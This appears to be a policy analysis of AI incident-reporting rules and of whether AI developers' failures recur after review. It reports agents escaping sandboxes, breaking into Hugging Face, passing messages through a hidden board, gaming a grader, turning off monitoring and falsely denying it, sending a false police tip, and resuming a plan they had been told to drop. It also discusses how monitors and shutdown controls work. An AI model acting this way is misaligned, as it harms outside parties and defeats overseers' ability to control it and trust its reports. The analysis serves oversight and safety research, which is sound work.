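The European Union comes closest. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Under the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply, a developer must describe the chain of events and provide a root cause analysis covering the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguard that failed or was bypassed. The first report on a serious cybersecurity breach is due within five days, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

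The two deadlines fit how investigations develop. OpenAI, for example, did not describe its training faults until its August report. If a law sets only a short deadline, the reports filed under it will contain mostly tactical causes or no causes at all.

Even so, a company could satisfy the European code without going above level 3. It would have to report that monitoring had failed, but not that executives had turned down a request for more of it. The Act also might not cover all of an incident like July's, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI could argue that its unreleased research model, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents, is exempt and that the Act applies only to GPT-5.6 Sol.

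A separate duty in the Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Once it applies, a provider that reports a serious incident must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, the provider must not change the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes. This protects the evidence, but the duty does not require the search to reach any particular level of cause.

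California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires much less. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. It doesn't have to explain why the failure occurred.

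SB 53 might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. The law mainly covers incidents that kill or injure people or do damage on a catastrophic scale. It also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A lawyer for OpenAI could cite Greenblatt's finding that the agents were mostly trying to fool a grader to argue that the law didn't apply.

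New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows a similar model with a 72-hour deadline.

| Rule | Does it require causes? | Highest cause level it must reach |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes, in a root cause analysis | 3 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | It requires an investigation | Not specified |
| California SB 53 | No | None |
| New York RAISE Act | No | None |

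SB 53's whistleblower protections may do more to expose strategic causes. The law bars employers from retaliating against employees who work on the most serious safety risks and report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities. An employee who had warned executives about missing safeguards could therefore tell the authorities what the company's own report left out, if the danger was serious enough to meet the law's definition.

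The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* noted in September that the United States has no federal equivalent of the European duty. It added that OpenAI had already used the European procedure to report an incident involving a German wiki. According to Ted Lieu's office, the proposed Kill Switch Act would make companies report incidents and failures to the government and would let the homeland security department order a model shut down. Reports under such a law would help officials respond to an emergency, but they would lead to prevention only if someone were required to analyse them.

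Senator Josh Hawley has asked questions closer to level 4. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, reports that he sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and the company's response, with answers due by 1 October, and planned a subcommittee investigation. Congress can demand documents that METR could only request. Members of Congress also have political reasons to find someone to blame, which may make witnesses defensive.

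### A framework for classifying causes

If a law did require incident reports to state causes, officials would need a consistent way to describe them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes three kinds of factor. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training data. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a document. Cognitive factors are errors in the agent's processing, such as misunderstanding a request.

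The July incident had all three. Training had rewarded out-of-bounds behaviour, many tasks were impossible, and the agents wrongly believed that the grader would check their methods. Sorting the causes this way helps because each needs a different remedy. For example, correcting the mistaken belief might have removed the main reason for attacking Hugging Face, but the next impossible task could still have led agents to go out of bounds.

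The framework also lists the information an investigator needs, mainly activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools the agent used. METR and Redwood had good logs but little information about training, which helps explain why they could describe the agents' reasoning much better than where it came from.

The framework has no separate category for management decisions. An analyst could record a lack of monitoring as a system weakness without asking why it was lacking. Like the original HFACS, which has no category for government, the framework would produce totals that leave out the highest-level causes. Officials could add headings for the organisation, its strategy and its regulation, and require investigators to explain any they leave blank.

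### The case for a standing board

Arnold and Llerena want a federal body that can investigate serious AI incidents, compel documents and testimony, and bring in specialists such as METR. They argue that no existing agency has both the mandate and the expertise. The dispute over the emails at OpenAI is the strongest evidence for their proposal. An investigator with the power to demand the messages could find out whether executives put release dates ahead of monitoring, which can't be learned from access to a model.

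A standing board could also compare companies. Several developers have disclosed incidents like OpenAI's, but reviewers at one company can't easily tell whether their company was unusually careless or whether competition pushes all developers towards the same risk. With evidence from several companies, a board could start to separate level 4 causes from level 5 causes, as the Cyber Safety Review Board did when it compared Microsoft's security with its competitors'.

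Opponents of a government board have several good arguments. Few people understand these systems well enough to investigate them, and most of those people work for the developers or for small groups that depend on the developers' cooperation. A board might take a year to report on a model that its developer had already retired. The board would also hold secrets that foreign intelligence services want. And companies might disclose less if every admission could start a federal inquiry. That risk is serious while so much of what outsiders know comes from voluntary disclosure.

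A board could answer some of these objections by copying the NTSB's rules on how companies take part in investigations and how its reports can be used in court. Congress would also have to require companies to report incidents, because otherwise they could avoid an inquiry by staying silent.

Choosing cases would be harder, because a board could not investigate every incident like the 44 that METR counted, and the amount of harm is a poor guide to how much there is to learn. Investigating an agent that left its test environment and did no damage may reveal the same decision about monitoring as investigating one that broke into another company. Congress could require an inquiry above a certain level of harm and let the board choose some near misses to investigate.

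Researchers also told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, an investigation board would need people who can study how training changes a model's behaviour and people who can question a chief executive about a schedule, as well as security specialists.

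Senator Markey's bill, which would create an independent board with subpoena power, is closer to this design than the other bill before Congress, which would create a board inside CISA. However, a board inside an existing agency might be quicker to set up.

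## Whether AI developers' failures recur after review

No standing board investigates AI incidents, so outsiders have to rely mostly on what the companies publish to judge whether failures recur. OpenAI has published enough dates for a rough test. Its staff noticed trouble three times in the six weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and made one repair. More failures followed OpenAI's August review.

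### Three warnings and one repair

The problem began with tasks that no agent could complete. According to OpenAI, on 8 May an agent in training needed files from the internet but had no permission to go online, and it tried and failed to get around the restriction. By 26 May other agents had got around it, partly by using information that agents had left for one another on an improvised message board. The table shows how staff responded.

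| Date | What staff noticed | What they did | Cause level addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | OpenAI reports no action | None |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to agents probing the research network during a security test | On-call staff advised that the test could continue | None |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | They took the service offline, closed the routes they knew about and restricted what agents could request | 1 and 2 |

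OpenAI resumed its security tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents had found a separate, previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and rebuilt their message board.

The repair fixed the fault it addressed, since agents had to find another way out. Responders also reported the flaw to the software's maker so that it could protect other customers. But agents still had impossible tasks, and their training had rewarded them for going out of bounds. OpenAI did not identify these level 3 causes until August. It had also trained the main research model during the weeks when agents could exchange messages and reach the internet. By July, part of the problem may therefore have been in the model itself, and repairing a server could not remove that part.

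The earlier model of twenty failure paths would overstate the benefit of this repair because it treats the paths as independent. An agent that finds one route closed can look for another, so closing one of three routes may hardly change the chance of an escape.

Poor communication made a deeper response less likely. By 5 July two groups of staff had seen the message board, but the leaders handling the outage did not know what it meant. OpenAI says staff erased the board as a side effect of rebuilding the service.

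The advice of 27 June is easy to criticise in hindsight. The test measured hacking skill, so responders may have expected to see agents attacking things. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, also goes further than OpenAI, which wrote about an earlier response but not about prevention. Stopping the test that day would have delayed the break-in, but would have prevented it only if staff had used the time to find out why agents kept leaving their environment, instead of closing one more gap.

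### The September escape

In August OpenAI promised to put several independent barriers between its agents and the internet. On 20 September, less than four weeks later, a model in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that should have kept it offline. Playtech's *OpenAI publică noi incidente cu AI care a încercat să ocolească regulile* reports that one restriction was too loose, and that OpenAI then added two barriers, either of which would have stopped the model. OpenAI had chosen a suitable remedy in August but had evidently not yet applied it to this route.

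Monitoring worked much better in September than in July, when agents had been on the internet for 11 days before an alert led staff to them. According to Business Today, the monitors flagged the September escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Yet Playtech reports that the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI's August plan allowed responders only 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm after the most severe alerts. Either this alert was rated less severe, the rule was not yet in force, or the responders missed the deadline.

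OpenAI has since built a central system that can stop any research task within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. If the system fails, frontier models stop working until it recovers. In September, most of the delay came after people had started looking at the alert, so a faster shutdown alone would have saved little time. The monitor can now trigger a stop automatically, which could save much more.

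OpenAI's wider response addressed higher-level causes than the July repair had. It paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, and kept the models offline when training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, sets out a policy of training frontier models without live internet access. It also describes safety reviews before a model moves to the next stage of development, and safety cases, which are reasoned arguments that an activity is safe enough to go ahead.

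Before July, OpenAI let some tasks use the internet through controlled channels because the work needed it. Ending this access is a level 4 remedy because it changes how much risk the company accepts in return for useful training. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow the release of models.

### Agents that disabled monitoring

Many of OpenAI's remedies depend on monitoring, which agents doing internal coding work weakened on 3 and 6 October. Mynavi News reports that the first agent took a researcher's instruction too broadly and stopped the monitor's warnings from reaching staff, although the monitor kept recording. The second left monitoring out of software it was rewriting, despite another agent's warning, and did not mention this when it reported the job finished. When asked, it gave an answer that OpenAI calls false. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own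 monitoring* (2026) also reports the denial.

OpenAI detected both cases the same day, but neither was severe enough to trigger an automatic stop. OpenAI also confirmed several earlier cases in which work had started with monitoring disabled. It has since set an automatic reviewer to stop agents that try to disable monitoring, and it is developing a system that will end any task that lacks the required monitoring. These remedies are stronger than an instruction to leave the monitor alone, because they still work if an agent misunderstands or ignores the instruction.

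The remedies do not explain the behaviour, and OpenAI says it does not "yet have a satisfying explanation", according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026). OpenAI suggests that the agents may have put their assigned task ahead of a safeguard whose purpose they did not fully understand. It is assessing whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid monitoring.

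In the 44 cases that METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists, no agent took effective steps to disable a monitor, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could catch all of them. After the October cases, developers can no longer assume that agents will leave the monitor running, although OpenAI caught both cases quickly.

### Late discovery at Anthropic

Anthropic's disclosures contain more information about how long it took to find failures than about whether they recurred. It began searching its test records on 23 July, and the break-ins it disclosed that month went back to April. Wider searches led to more disclosures in September and October.

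The October report was about Claude models that had tried to break into or interfere with US government websites, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. One model, told to perform example tasks on random web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The department said the tip had been flagged as spam.

The tip was dated 18 July, five days before Anthropic began its search, so it does not count as a failure after review, even though it was disclosed later. Engadget gives no dates for the other events in the report, so they cannot be placed before or after the review. The case that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August also came too early to test Anthropic's later remedies. These disclosures therefore show no clear repeat after review, but a failure in October might not come to light until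 the new year if Anthropic took as long to find it as it did the one in April.

Anthropic has stopped running some tests on public websites and has moved others offline or rebuilt them. Like OpenAI's ban on internet access in frontier training, these changes remove a hazard instead of relying on models to behave well around it.

OpenAI has also reported some events well after they happened. One report describes a model that returned to a forbidden plan on 27 May, after a researcher had told it to stop and it had agreed. This failure happened before the July intrusion, although OpenAI did not begin publishing such reports until September.

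### Three meanings of repeat

A later failure can involve the same fault as an earlier one, such as a particular software flaw. It can also involve the same class of fault, as when agents again leave their environment but through a different flaw. Or the two failures can share a strategic cause, even if the faults differ.

| Later event | Same fault? | Same class of fault? | Same strategic cause? |
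|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's escape of 8 July, after the repair of 5 July | No | Yes | Probably, because tests still ran with weaker safeguards than products |
| OpenAI's escape of 20 September, after the August review | No | Yes | Unclear, because monitoring was now on but the barriers were incomplete |
| OpenAI's monitoring cases of 3 and 6 October | No | Not an escape, but similar to earlier cases of work with monitoring off | Unclear |
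| Anthropic's false tip of 18 July | Not a repeat, because it came before the review | Not a repeat | Not a repeat |

OpenAI's local repairs seem to have held, since none of its later incidents involved a flaw it had already fixed. But the same class of fault recurred within three days of the July repair and again within four weeks of the August report.

The last column depends on which strategic cause a reviewer has in mind. If the cause was OpenAI's acceptance of unmonitored tests, the company had largely corrected it by September. If the cause was a readiness to advance models faster than their safeguards, the September escape is consistent with that, but one escape does not establish it, since a company with a sensible policy can still configure a barrier badly.

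The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, attributes the July attack to the broader cause, a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The state still has to prove this in court. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. If its competitors' failures do have the same origin, competition between developers (a level 5 cause) becomes a more plausible explanation than one company's culture, though it would not excuse OpenAI's decision to let the June test continue.

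### Better detection or the same cause

One reason for optimism is that OpenAI now responds much faster. In the summer, nearly eight weeks passed between the first known unauthorised internet access and the decision to stop the tests. In September it took less than three hours, and the company then paused its most important training. A review is valuable if it keeps the next escape from becoming a break-in, even if it cannot prevent every escape.

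OpenAI's other evidence is a replay of the July incident. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), which the company published on 29 October, describes tests of its monitors on recorded incidents. In the replay, the new system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the real break-in at Hugging Face. According to the Tribune, OpenAI believes responders would have had time to intervene "well before" agents reached external services.

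No outsider has published a check of the replay. Like OpenAI's August estimate, it is weakened by hindsight, because OpenAI had used what it knew about July to improve the monitors. The replay also assumes that responders would have acted on the warning, but in June they received a real warning and let the test continue. The September escape is better evidence because the monitors had to detect a new incident, although OpenAI supplied those timings too.

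A pessimist can answer that the models are still looking for ways around their limits. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, a July essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument. It accepts that a developer can learn by releasing models and finding problems, but only if the developer corrects the underlying problem. According to the essay, a developer that patches "the marginal issue over and over" is "sitting on a time bomb". The essay also rejects monitoring as a medium- or long-term solution for models that keep trying to escape.

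Both readings can be right because they concern different causes. OpenAI has probably become better at detecting and stopping escapes, while models' tendency to attempt them has persisted at least in part. The November policy goes further than patching, but it is too new to judge. The October cases do not test it, since they happened in coding work and the ban on internet access covers training.

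If no escapes were reported in October and November, that would be weak evidence that anything had improved. If we count the escapes of late May, early July and September as three episodes in four months, the rate is 0.75 a month. If nothing had changed and escapes happened at random, there would still be about a 22 per cent chance of none in those two months. Over four months that chance would fall to about 5 per cent, but we would still have to assume that OpenAI had found and published every escape.

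### Why counts mislead

Reported incidents can rise while actual incidents fall. Suppose a developer has 100 incidents in one year and reports the 20 per cent it detects. If it has 60 incidents in the year after a review and detects 70 per cent of them, its reported incidents rise from 20 to 42.

| | Before the review | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 100 | 60 |
| Share detected | 20% | 70% |
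| Reported incidents | 20 | 42 |
| Undetected incidents | 80 | 18 |

Reports have more than doubled, although the developer has become safer. But if it still detected only 20 per cent of incidents, 42 reports would mean 210 actual incidents, so the number of reports alone doesn't show whether safety has improved or become much worse.

The number of failures also depends on how much work agents do. *OpenAI Pauses Advanced AI Model After Repeated Security Evasions* cites a study, funded by the AI Security Institute, in which reports of AI systems misleading people or getting around safeguards rose fivefold over a few months, up to early 2026. If people had also given AI systems five times as many tasks, the number of reports per task would not have changed.

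Companies also choose what to publish. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced six reports on 16 September, and the total later reached nine. OpenAI says these are not all the cases it has investigated. California says in its complaint that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The difference between these counts does not show that failures became more common, because the complaint's introduction does not date the 80 incidents or define a loss of control. One count might treat the attack on Hugging Face as a single incident and another as dozens.

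Comparisons between companies are also unreliable. METR took 24 of its 44 cases from public sources, 21 from the safety documents that Anthropic publishes with its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. The sevenfold difference may only reflect how much each company published, rather than how often its agents misbehaved. METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

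### What data would settle it

To find out whether failures have become rarer, an outside analyst would need a list of every incident above a fixed severity, with the dates when it happened, when staff detected it and when they stopped it. To calculate a rate, the analyst would also need to know how much work agents did in each period.

A developer could estimate how many incidents it misses by checking a random sample of unflagged activity. OpenAI already sends a random 5 per cent of the activity that its first layer of monitoring does not flag to a second layer. In the invented example, a 5 per cent sample would contain about four of the 80 undetected incidents before the review and about one of the 18 after it. If the second layer recognised every incident in the sample, multiplying its count by 20 would give a rough estimate of the total missed. Counts this small are unreliable, so the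 developer would need a larger sample or several years of results. The estimate would also leave out any behaviour that the second layer did not recognise.

Outsiders could test the monitors more severely with incidents that OpenAI had never studied, such as recordings from another developer. They could also plant examples of misbehaviour in ordinary work without telling the responders, and measure how long they took to stop it.

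Testing whether the underlying tendency has weakened requires a different experiment. In a sealed environment, outsiders could give each new model the same set of tasks with no permitted solution and count how often it tried to break its restrictions. Counting all attempts, including failed ones, would measure the model's behaviour rather than the strength of the barriers around it. They would have to keep some tasks secret, because a developer could otherwise train a model to pass the test without changing how it behaves elsewhere.

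Outsiders are gaining access to some of the necessary records. Apollo Research, one of four groups OpenAI has invited in as assessors, will see flagged behaviour and records of interventions, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Inc. Russia reports that Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance. California says in its complaint that OpenAI has refused to give the state detailed information about all the incidents the company knows of.

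None of these measurements would establish whether a strategic cause had recurred. An investigator would need to know who approved each test or training run, what warnings they had received, and whether they had ever delayed one because its safeguards were not ready. If managers had overruled similar warnings before July and again after August, that would be good evidence of the same strategic cause, even if the agents had done different things.
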